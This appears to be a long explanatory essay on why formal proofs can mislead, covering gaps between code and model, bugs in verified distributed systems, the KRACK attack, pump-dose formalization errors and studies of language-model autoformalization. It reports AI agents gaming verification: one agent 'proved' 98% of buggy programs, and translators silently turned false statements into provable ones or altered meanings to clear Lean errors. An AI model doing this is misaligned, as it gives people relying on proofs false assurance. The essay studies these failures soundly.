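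Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, measured how often this happens. They gave language models the source code of eleven real systems, from 175 to 5,360 lines long, and asked for TLA+ models. Software then checked each result in four ways:

- Syntax: is it valid TLA+?
- Runtime: can a model checker run it without errors?
- Conformance: can it reproduce what the real system does? The researchers added logging to the system, ran it, and checked whether the model could take the same steps.
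- Invariants: does it satisfy the safety and liveness properties expected of the system?

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on all four measures for a spinlock, a simple lock that makes one part of a program wait for another. It scored only 7.69% on conformance for Etcd, a data store used in cloud computing. Etcd runs on several computers, which use a protocol called Raft to agree on the same sequence of commands even if some of them crash. An agent that translated the code statement by statement raised the score to 15.38%. The three other language models never produced a model of Etcd good enough to test for conformance.

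Newer language models do better. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports the benchmark team's 2026 rerun, in which the leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

The team had first noticed the problem when it asked Claude for a specification of Etcd's version of Raft. The result passed the syntax check and ran in the model checker, but it was essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. A proof about it would have confirmed that Raft works as published, without revealing any mistakes made by Etcd's programmers.

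A model of ZooKeeper, which helps groups of servers coordinate, had two subtler errors. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and when a server changes its vote, the new one overwrites the old. The model kept both, so it could reach vote counts that never occur in the real system. Also, when a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it advances its own round counter and then processes the message. Servers in the model rejected such messages, although they arrive in every election.

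The second error is more dangerous for proving a safety property. If a model allows everything the real system can do, plus some things it can't, a successful proof still covers the real system, and the extra behavior can at worst cause a false alarm. If the model leaves out real behavior, the proof doesn't cover that behavior, and a bug there goes unnoticed.

The 46% figure has limits. A blog review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) notes that most of the benchmark's distributed systems are variations on one problem, getting computers to agree on a value or a leader. The figure also covers only language models working without specialized tools. The team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and invariants on the current tasks, but those marks cover only what the logged runs exercised. In one case, the runs never used one of a lock's functions, so the benchmark could not score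 it.

Imperfect models can still be useful for finding bugs because an engineer can check each reported bug against the code. In the 2025 study, AI-written models reproduced known bugs in five systems. A proof reports no bugs, so it gives the engineer nothing to check in this way.

Lahiri tested AI-written proofs on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. When one agent controlled both the model and the proof, with a verifier but no further restrictions, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones, so its proofs were worthless as evidence. Lahiri then split the work into stages, so that the agent translated the program without seeing the goal and could not alter the translation while it searched for a proof. This version gave a verdict on only 128 of the 206 programs, but 92% of its verdicts were right. Most of the wrong ones came from a mistaken precondition.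 A buyer of an AI-written proof therefore needs to know whether the agent could change the model or the assumptions after seeing what it had to prove.

### Connecting the model to the code

One remedy is to have a program with fixed rules translate the code into a formal model. The rules can be wrong too, but Tolmach and Klaus note that correcting a rule corrects every formal model that used it, whereas correcting a language model's output fixes only that output. Developers can also prove the translator correct by showing that it handles each construct of the programming language correctly and extending that result to whole programs, which are built from those constructs. CompCert's developers did this for their compiler.

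Mechanical translation produces a model as detailed as the code. When the model is a simpler, handwritten design, a refinement proof can connect the two. It starts with a mapping from each state of the code to a state of the design. The proof then shows that:

1. every starting state of the code maps to a starting state of the design;
2. every step of the code maps either to a step that the design allows or to no change at all.

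By induction, every run of the code corresponds to a run of the design, so an invariant proved about the design also holds for the code through the mapping. Suppose the pump's code keeps a list of the boluses from the past hour, while the design has only their total. The mapping adds up the list. When the code appends a 3 mg bolus, the total must rise by 3 mg, and the design must allow a bolus at that moment. If the code drops boluses from the list after 50 minutes instead of 60, the total falls before the design allows it to, and the proof fails at that step.

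Differential fuzzing, which takes less work, runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. This is ordinary testing, so the formula from the previous section applies. Even if the proof about the model covers every case, this method gives only statistical evidence that the proof applies to the program.

Programs also change after the proof is finished. MongoDB, a database company, writes TLA+ specifications for some of its riskiest algorithms. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis asks how engineers can keep the code and the specifications consistent as the code changes. A buyer needs to budget for repeating the check with each release, or accept that the proof describes an old version.

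### Bugs in three verified systems

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything it relies on without proving. It includes the checker and the hardware, and usually a description of the program's surroundings. Such descriptions can take a lot of work to build and maintain. Lahiri notes that the developers of a Microsoft tool for checking device drivers spent decades on their models of the operating system.

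Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs. Eleven either arose when the program ran out of a resource or were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The table gives the assumption that failed in each of these cases.

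| System | Assumption | What happened when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | A partial request crashed the server |
| Verdi | A client's text never contains the characters that separate commands | A client could hide extra commands inside one command |
| Verdi | A crash never interrupts an update to the disk (two bugs) | The server could not restart, or it lost data |
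| Verdi | A saved file that will not open does not exist | The server responded as if earlier operations had never happened |
| Verdi | Messages are never too long, and memory never runs out (three bugs) | Servers crashed or stopped responding when one had fallen far behind |
| Chapar | The network delivers each message exactly once (two bugs) | Clients saw old data, or an effect without its cause |
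| Chapar | A software library discards a message that it fails to send | Leftover pieces joined later messages and corrupted stored data |

Three more bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools, and two of these could let an incorrect program pass verification. The last two were in specifications. One of Chapar's checks repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had set out to prove.

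Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no mistakes in the three systems' verified protocol implementations. Such protocols are notoriously difficult to get right, and mature systems without proofs had many mistakes in them. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected to this comparison because a buyer wants to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same effort. On this view, the verified systems should be compared with systems that someone checked equally hard by other means. The study doesn't settle that question, and it covered only three research prototypes.

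The bugs clustered in a few hundred lines where verified code met everything else. Those lines were a tiny part of the trusted base, so a buyer has a good idea of where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for those parts, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its shim layer.

### An attack that left the proofs intact

The 2017 KRACK attack on Wi-Fi did not violate any property that had been proved. When a device joins a network protected by WPA2, the standard Wi-Fi security protocol at the time, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that this four-way handshake was secure. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts how the vulnerability still went unnoticed for many years, until Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven discovered it.

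The device installs the key when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends that message again. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the device install the same key again and reset its packet counter. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. After the reset, the device reuses the same streams, so an attacker who knows the contents of one packet can work out the contents of another with the same counter value.

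The attacker never learns the key, so the handshake's proven guarantee still holds. The encryption method was also proved secure, assuming that no counter value is used twice with the same key. The handshake was supposed to ensure this, but its proof did not cover how often a device installs the key. Vanhoef (2017) said in a conference talk that each part had been proved secure, but nobody had proved that the combination was.

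A more careful proof of the official requirements would not have helped either, because the list of required security properties was too short. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* describes formal models of the handshake that are open to KRACK but violate none of the properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires. In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. The model includes the handshake, the encryption and how they interact, and the paper uses it to prove that suitable countermeasures work. A buyer who receives separate proofs of two components should check that each assumption in one appears as a proved result in the other.

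### The objection from physical machines

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare looked forward to proofs of programs, compilers and hardware that would leave only the reliability of the electronics in doubt. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proof cannot remove this remaining doubt, even in principle. He reasoned that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves.

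Proofs of memory safety assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014 researchers showed that this assumption is false on some memory chips, where a program that repeatedly reads one part of memory can change nearby data it has no permission to access. This effect is called Rowhammer.

Fetzer is right that no proof can rule out a hardware fault. But no engineering calculation can guarantee how a physical object will behave, and engineers still use them. A proof narrows the search when something goes wrong. If a pump exceeds its proved dose limit, one of the proof's assumptions has failed. Fonseca and colleagues left hardware faults out of their study, so it can't show how often hardware is the cause.

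The 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, makes a different argument, though people sometimes attribute the same objection to it. It objects that program proofs lack a social process for checking them, that success with small algorithms does not carry over to large systems, that real programs constantly change, and that their specifications are too complex. The paper remains controversial. In *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) recalls that when an editor chose it for a collection of classic papers, a colleague wanted it left out.

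In a 2026 reassessment summarized by Aktagon Signals, Gavran finds that some of these objections have aged better than others. Fully automatic verification reasonably seemed out of reach in 1979, but AI tools are quickly changing that. Constant change is a weaker objection, because when the code and the specification disagree, people can decide which to correct. Writing a specification is still difficult, although modern languages let engineers explore unusual cases before committing to one. Gavran also thinks the 1979 paper overlooked the benefits of partial verification, such as a better design.

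Gavran thinks the strongest objection is that reliability also depends on peer review, reuse of established designs and layers of defense, and that verification doesn't replace any of these. The bugs in Verdi and Chapar support this. Most crashed or hung a server, and routine tests with a full disk or a dropped packet would have caught several.

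## How errors enter when a requirement is made formal

The bugs in Verdi and Chapar were mostly in places the proofs did not cover. But even a proof that covers the whole system can mislead people, because the formula may not mean the same thing as the sentence it came from. These translation errors often come from small decisions the person writing the formula makes without noticing.

To formalize the rule that a pump must deliver no more than 10 mg in any hour, someone has to choose variables and units, types, triggering conditions, boundaries, a time window, exceptions and defaults. The limit is realistic, since FPnotebook, an online medical reference, uses 10 mg as its example of a one-hour maximum for morphine.

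### From words to variables

The variable D stands for the amount delivered, but "delivered" could mean pumped or received. Before connecting a patient, a nurse primes the pump by running drug through the tube to push out the air. If D includes everything the motor moves, priming uses up part of the patient's allowance. If D includes only drug that enters the vein, the formal model must represent priming and infusion separately.

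Units need the same care. According to ICU Medical's *LifeCare PCA Infusion System Operating Manual* (2017), hospital staff choose the units for each drug, so a bare "10" in a formula is ambiguous. Kansas State University's mock pump requirements, *Open PCA System Requirements* (2020), limit the volume of drug infused over a period of time when a clinician orders a bolus, but give the limit in ml/hr, which is a unit of rate. A limit of 5 could therefore mean a total of 5 ml in an hour, which would allow a 1 ml dose in six minutes, or a maximum flow of 5 ml/hr at every moment, which would forbid that dose because it flows at 10 ml/hr.

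A variable's type determines which values it can take and how arithmetic works on it. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes formulas that look right on paper but compute something else. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. An engineer might define a patient's remaining allowance as 10 − delivered, use natural numbers for both, and state the dose limit as "the remaining allowance is never negative". After the pump delivers 12 mg, the remaining allowance is 0, so the rule still holds, as it would for any pump and any amount delivered, even the whole reservoir.

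A triggering condition determines when a rule applies. Under the Kansas State requirements, the pump must refuse a patient's request for a bolus if the full dose would break the limit, but it may start a clinician's bolus and must stop partway if continuing would break the limit. An engineer who writes the same condition for both kinds of bolus changes the meaning of one of the requirements.

The same document gives two delays for the alarm that sounds when a patient's bolus flows too fast, ten seconds in one passage and one minute in another. If both passages mean "if the fault lasts longer than this, the alarm sounds", a pump can satisfy both by sounding the alarm at ten seconds. If they mean "if and only if", after thirty seconds the pump must both sound the alarm and stay silent.

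Ordinary verbs can also leave a delay unstated. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an aerospace requirement that in a certain mode "the output will be set to" one of four navigation computations. The language model GPT-4o wrote a formula that requires this immediately. Ma and colleagues consider that wrong because the system may need time to choose, and their own formula requires it eventually. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a system that took an hour would satisfy their formula, and someone still has to ask the engineers how long a delay is acceptable.

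Boundaries are easy to get wrong because they affect so few cases. "No more than 10 mg" clearly allows exactly 10. The Kansas State requirements are less clear about the maximum dose, which has been "reached" in the description of the event but "exceeded" in the steps that follow. At exactly the maximum, a pump built to the description issues a warning and slows down, while one built to the steps carries on.

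### Two readings of "any hour"

"Any hour" could mean any hour on the clock, such as 9:00 to 10:00, or any stretch of sixty minutes. If t counts minutes from midnight, the clock-hour version is:

for every whole number k ≥ 0, D(60k + 60) − D(60k) ≤ 10

The sliding-window version is the formula used so far:

for every t ≥ 0, D(t + 60) − D(t) ≤ 10

Suppose a pump with no background flow gives 10 mg at 9:55 (minute 595) and another 10 mg at 10:05 (minute 605). The clock-hour formula compares D at minutes 540, 600 and 660. D rises by 10 mg between 9:00 and 10:00 and by 10 mg between 10:00 and 11:00, so the schedule is acceptable. The sliding formula also covers windows such as 9:50 to 10:50, where D(650) − D(590) = 20 mg, twice the limit.

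A manufacturer could build a pump that provably meets the clock-hour formula. The pump keeps a running total, resets it to zero after each clock hour, and blocks any bolus that would take the total past 10 mg. A bolus given exactly on the hour counts toward the hour that is ending. The total is zero after a reset and at most 10 mg after a bolus, because the pump would otherwise have blocked the bolus. Nothing else changes the total, so it never exceeds 10 mg. The proof is correct, but the pump can still give a patient 20 mg in ten minutes by delivering 10 mg shortly before a reset and 10 mg shortly after it.

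The sliding formula implies the clock-hour formula, because every clock hour is a sixty-minute period. The clock-hour formula guarantees only that no sixty-minute period contains more than 20 mg, because such a period can overlap two clock hours. Halving the clock-hour limit to 5 mg would make the pump safe under either reading, but the pump then could not give enough to a patient who needed 6 mg in one hour and nothing in the hours around it.

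Commercial pumps can use yet another definition. Hospira's *Lifecare PCA Operating Manual* describes the limit as applying to a rolling period of separate six-minute blocks. One way to build this is to add up the doses in the current block and the nine before it. If a block starts at 9:00, the pump drops it at 10:00, so a dose given at 9:05 no longer counts, although only 55 minutes have passed. Counting ten earlier blocks instead of nine would close this gap, but the pump would then sometimes refuse a dose because of one given more than an hour earlier.

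The table shows how three versions treat two doses of 10 mg.

| Version | 9:55 and 10:05 | 9:05 and 10:01 | 9:05 and 10:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock hour | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Current six-minute block and the nine before it | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sliding window | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

The last column depends on which end points the window includes. D(t) includes a dose given at minute t, so the sliding formula never counts two doses exactly sixty minutes apart in the same window. If the window included both end points, the pump would have to refuse the second dose.

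The length of the window matters too. FPnotebook gives 40 mg as an example of a four-hour maximum. That averages 10 mg an hour, but unless another rule prevents it, the limit allows the pump to deliver all 40 mg in the first hour.

### Exceptions and defaults

A short rule rarely lists its exceptions. When a pump built to the Kansas State requirements reaches its dose limit, it must keep infusing at 1 ml an hour to keep the vein open. Suppose the limit is 10 mg in any hour, each milliliter contains 1 mg, and the pump has delivered 10 mg in the past half hour. Over the next half hour it adds 0.5 mg, for a total of 10.5 mg in the hour. A formula that states only the limit would forbid this required infusion, so it needs an exception, and somebody has to decide how much extra drug is acceptable.

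Another possible exception is the loading dose, an extra dose that a clinician can program at any time during treatment. The definition in Hospira's manual counts patient-requested doses and continuous delivery toward the limit but does not mention loading doses. An engineer working only from that definition would probably leave them out, while a doctor who thinks of the limit as protecting the patient's breathing would probably want them included.

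The word "unless" often introduces an exception, but it is ambiguous. If a pump must infuse unless a nurse presses stop, it might resume as soon as the nurse releases the button, or it might wait for a new command. Ma and colleagues examine a requirement that a navigation system average the angles from two modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o translated "unless" as "if not", which Ma and colleagues classify as an error. Their own version uses "until".

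The expert's version also has a problem, because "A until B" in standard temporal logic requires B to happen eventually. If both modules keep working and GPS never returns, the system violates the formula even if it averages the angles correctly throughout. The "weak until" operator avoids this by allowing A to continue forever. Comparing a translation with an expert's version is therefore unreliable when the expert's version contains errors.

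When a requirement leaves something unstated, the formal version fills the gap with a default. The rule limits how much the patient receives, but the sliding formula limits only how much each pump delivers. The formula starts at minute 0, and a new pump starts with an empty record, so earlier doses aren't counted. If a nurse replaces a faulty pump that has just delivered 10 mg, the new one can deliver another 10 mg straight away. The patient then gets 20 mg, even though each pump obeys the formula.

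### Why the proof checker cannot detect the change

A proof checker tests whether a proof derives a statement from given definitions and assumptions. Suppose one hospital wants a clock-hour limit and another wants a sliding limit, but both submit the clock-hour formula with the same proof. The files are identical, so the checker must give both hospitals the same result. It accepts the proof, but the formula expresses only the first hospital's requirement. A better checker could not detect the second hospital's mistake, because the files don't record what either hospital meant.

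The second hospital could write the sliding limit as another formula and ask for a proof that the pump satisfies it. That attempt would fail and reveal the mistake. But somebody would first have to notice that the two readings differ, and the new formula could contain errors too. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls the match between a specification and its purpose "entirely separate" from the match between a program and its specification. Fedorin adds that for most software the purpose depends on the outside world, which makes the first match hard to ensure with a programming language.

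### Kinds of translation error

Much of the research on translation errors concerns mathematics, where people increasingly use autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) call a change of meaning "semantic drift". Their main example is a theorem about compact sets, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For a function f on a set K, a faithful version requires a single point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

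A function f has a maximum if there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x). If "there is an x" and "for every y" are swapped, the theorem requires only that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is always true because x can be y. Lean accepts this statement, and anyone can prove it in a line, but it doesn't establish that f has a maximum.

Another version is false because it omits the condition that K contains at least one point, and a function on the empty set has no maximum. The English sentence also omits this condition, because mathematicians take it for granted. A word-for-word translation would therefore be wrong, so the translator has to add the condition.

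Mohammad and Sheikh sort drift into four classes: swapped quantifiers, missing hypotheses, conclusions that claim more than the original, and changed types. The first four rows of the table apply these to a pump, and the other three show errors common in software specifications.

| Error | Intended meaning | Formal version | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped quantifiers | One button stops every kind of infusion | Every kind of infusion has a button that stops it | A nurse in a hurry may press the wrong button |
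| Missing hypothesis | If the reservoir contains enough drug, a permitted request leads to a bolus | A permitted request leads to a bolus | No pump can comply once its reservoir is empty |
| Changed conclusion | When the reservoir is low, the pump runs no faster than the background rate | When the reservoir is low, the pump stops | The patient loses pain relief while some drug remains |
| Changed type | Doses are in milligrams, with decimals | Doses are in whole milligrams, rounded down | Four doses of 2.9 mg count as 8 mg instead of 11.6 mg |
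| Impossible condition | The alarm sounds if the flow is below 1 or above 10 ml/hr | The alarm sounds if the flow is below 1 and above 10 ml/hr | The alarm never has to sound |
| Postcondition too weak | The function sorts the dose records by time | The function returns a list in time order | The function may return an empty list |
| Constraint too strong | Six minutes must pass between one bolus and the next | Six minutes must pass between the last button press and the next bolus | A patient who presses every five minutes gets only the first dose |

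Engineers discover some of these errors when the proof fails. Nobody can prove that a pump with an empty reservoir delivers a bolus, so the engineer has to look for the missing hypothesis. A constraint that is too strong may also make the proof fail. But if the engineer then changes the pump instead of the formula, the proof will succeed and patients will be left in pain.

Errors that weaken the formula are harder to notice, because they make the proof easier. An extra condition after "if" weakens a rule, since it applies to fewer cases, while an extra demand after "then" strengthens it.

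No list of error categories is definitive. Wang and colleagues reviewed about 2,000 pairs of sentences and faulty translations and arrived at 28 categories, which they had to rank by priority because one mistake can fit several. For someone who relies on a proof, whether the formula is too weak or too strong usually matters more than the category of the mistake.

Mohammad and Sheikh also ran a pilot study to get an early estimate of how often drift occurs. People labeled 400 randomly chosen outputs of an autoformalization system and found drift in 19% of the formalizations of graduate-level analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus. The four classes covered 94% of all the drift found in the pilot.

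The 19% is only a rough guide. It comes from one unnamed system and one branch of mathematics, and the paper doesn't specify how many of the 400 outputs were in that branch. The margin of sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way if all of them were, and about 8 if only 100 were. The rate for hospital requirements could be quite different, because hospital staff often lack the precise, shared definitions that mathematicians have.

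The labels may also contain mistakes, since one of the paper's case studies does. It concerns a theorem about groups, which are structures where every element has an inverse, as 5 has −5 under addition. The theorem is that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The machine's version replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this as a harmless difference of convention, but the theorem needs inverses and is false for monoids. One counterexample maps the whole numbers from 0 up, under addition, to "true" and "false", combined with "or". Only 0 goes to "false", which is the identity, but 1 and 2 both go to "true", as does every other number.

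### Claims that are true of nothing

A claim is vacuous if it is true only because its conditions can never be met, or because it demands nothing. One example is the rule that the alarm must sound when flow is both below 1 and above 10 ml/hr. No flow can be both, and in logic "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so a pump with no alarm at all satisfies the rule.

Vacuity can also come from several rules that are sensible separately but contradict one another. The Kansas State requirements contain these three:

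- Any alarm stops the background flow, so that the pump either halts or drops to 1 ml/hr.
- Warnings are low-priority alarms.
- During a warning that the background flow is too low, the pump continues at the background rate.

A human reader takes the last rule as an exception to the first, but a literal translation applies both rules at once. If the prescribed background rate is 5 ml/hr, the pump must run at 5 ml/hr and also at either 0 or 1 ml/hr during such a warning, which is impossible.

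Suppose an engineer gives these rules to an SMT solver as assumptions and asks whether a patient can receive an overdose during this warning. The solver returns "unsat", meaning that no such case exists, because the warning can never occur under these assumptions. Every claim about the warning is therefore true, so the result does not show that patients are safe. The solver would also return "unsat" if asked whether a patient can avoid an overdose during the warning. If the engineer had instead tried to prove that a working pump obeys all three rules, the proof would have failed and exposed the contradiction.

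### When the requirement itself is wrong

A formula can match its requirement and still cause harm if the requirement is mistaken. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The official account is *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

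An A320 slows down partly with ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forward. Both are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's logic allowed them only when it was on the ground. The logic defined this as follows:

- spoilers: both main landing gear legs compressed, or the wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots;
- reversers: both main landing gear legs compressed.

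Compressing a leg took a load of at least 6,300 kg.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind, and they banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 m from its start. The wings were still producing a lot of lift, and the left gear did not touch down until 1,525 m, nine seconds later. The logic did not release the spoilers and reversers until then. The aircraft could not stop on the 1,275 m of wet runway that remained. It left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m beyond the end.

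The Main Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable and that the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. Both systems worked once their conditions were met. But the logic's definition of "on the ground" was too narrow, because it did not cover an aircraft rolling along a runway on one leg. A proof that the logic followed this definition would have been valid, but it would not have shortened the delay.

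The definition was one cause of the accident, but the Main Commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, including continuing when they could still have aborted the landing. The Commission listed the aircraft's design as a contributing factor and recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated how much each factor mattered. If the logic had required only one main leg and the nose wheel, as on the Airbus A330, the aircraft would have stopped about 2,745 m along the 2,800 m runway. It would also have stopped in time at a lower speed, or if its tires had not been sliding on a film of water. Leyman calculated that the existing logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots, which left a margin of only 3 knots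 for gusts.

Whether this was a mistranslation or a mistaken requirement depends on which text counts as the original. If the requirement was "allow the spoilers only on the ground", then the conditions about legs and wheels were a poor translation of "on the ground". If it already contained those conditions, the logic followed it exactly and the requirement was wrong. A project that keeps only the detailed version cannot check it against the original purpose.

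If the doctor who set the pump's limit wrote "any hour" and meant any sixty minutes, the clock-hour formula is a mistranslation, and the doctor could spot the error in the 9:55 and 10:05 schedule. If 10 mg is too much for a particular patient, the requirement itself is mistaken, and even a perfect translation preserves the mistake. FPnotebook gives a typical hourly morphine dose of 3 mg at age 30 and 1.25 mg at age 70, so a 10 mg limit is eight times the typical dose for the older patient. *Acute Pain Management*, a clinical reference, reports no good evidence that one-hour or four-hour limits have any benefit. Checking whether a limit is right requires data from patients, because comparing the formula with the sentence only tests the translation.

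## How often language models get the formal version wrong

Language models now write many of the formal statements that people then prove, so the chance of a translation error increasingly depends on the models. The pilot by Mohammad and Sheikh did not name its system, so studies that tested named models on hundreds or thousands of statements provide better evidence. Those studies found failure rates from about 1% to more than 75%. Much of that range comes from differences between the models, and some from differences in what the researchers counted as a failure.

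### Textbook mathematics

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Lean can check that a translation compiles, meaning that its syntax and types are correct. The textbooks have no official Lean versions for comparison, so two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each compiled translation with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. A translation counted as faithful only if both grades were at least 9.

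| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt without tools | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages from Lean | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and drafts from another model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt without tools | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt without tools | 96.0% | 83.3% |

(GPT-5.2 alone graded the last two systems, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not available.)

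Error messages from Lean helped GPT-5.2 more than any other tool, but they also led to many more unfaithful statements. The number of statements that compiled but failed the grading rose from nine without error messages to 76 with them. A model can often make an error message go away by changing what the statement means. Long repairs were a warning sign. When GPT-5.2 had error messages, the graders accepted 83% of the translations it finished in one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, so the repairs may not be the only cause of the lower acceptance rate.

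One of the faulty translations concerned sets of matrices. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, which not all square matrices do. Lean's mathematics library, however, gives every square matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which shows how hard such errors are to see.

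The same reviewers examined all 67 of the fully equipped GPT-5.2 system's statements that compiled but failed the grading. By majority vote, they confirmed 54 as errors and judged 13 faithful. An expert checked 70 of the system's accepted statements and found three errors. Together, these figures suggest that about 30% of its compiled statements were wrong.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their compiled statements, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only four, one from GPT-6 Astra and three from Opus 5.5. Most of the other 50 were faithful translations that GPT-5.2 had wrongly rejected.

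This is what one would expect when an imperfect judge grades a good translator. Let e be the share of compiled statements that are wrong, f the share of faithful statements that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong statements that it accepts. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are wrong, it rejects 270 wrong statements and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 wrong statements and 99 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are real errors. An older model's rejection rate can therefore greatly exaggerate a newer model's error rate.

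The four errors are still a minimum, because nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of review on statements that people had already labeled, it missed about one error in six. If the grading and the review caught the newer models' errors as reliably as the older system's, fewer than 2% of the newer models' compiled statements would be wrong. But counts this small leave a wide margin of error, and newer models may make subtler mistakes. Opus 5.5 also reviewed its own work, and the textbooks are public, so they may have been in both models' training data.

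### False statements that become provable

Nearly all of those textbook statements were true. Real requirements contain mistakes, and a faithful translation has to preserve them so that someone can find them. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translators preserve mistakes. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems then translated the true and false versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each result. Cornish and colleagues call it a silent correction when a translator turns a false step into a provable statement.

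In one example, a step starts from 3^x = 5 and reaches a result of 45. A step of this form would be:

if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 9 × 5 = 45

The altered version replaces 45 with 51. If x can be any real number, the altered step is false, because x ≈ 1.465 satisfies 3^x = 5 and gives 45. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, correctly treated x as a real number in the true version but made it a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The condition after "if" therefore can't be met, which makes the whole statement vacuously true. Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51 or any other number.

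The four specialized translators, Kimina, Goedel, Herald and StepFun, all made many silent corrections. The four general-purpose models, Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, because developers train specialized translators to produce statements that Lean can prove. Goedel was the best of the specialized translators at translating true steps, but it also turned the most false steps into provable statements on the three harder sets of problems.

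Other studies have found the same tendency. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* tested seven models that translate whole proofs. When a value, symbol or step in a proof had been altered, the models usually failed to reproduce the change. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that helps students write proofs. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of the students' 1,038 correct steps and 22 of their 117 incorrect ones, an error rate about ten times as high. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean would not compile the faulty statement, so the system kept revising it until the mistake was gone.

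A silent correction can be harmful even when it produces a sensible formula. The Kansas State pump requirements contradict one another about what the pump should do during a low-flow warning. If a translator silently resolved the contradiction, the resulting specification could be consistent, and a pump could provably meet it. But the written requirements would still conflict, and someone using them to write the nurses' manual might resolve the conflict the other way.

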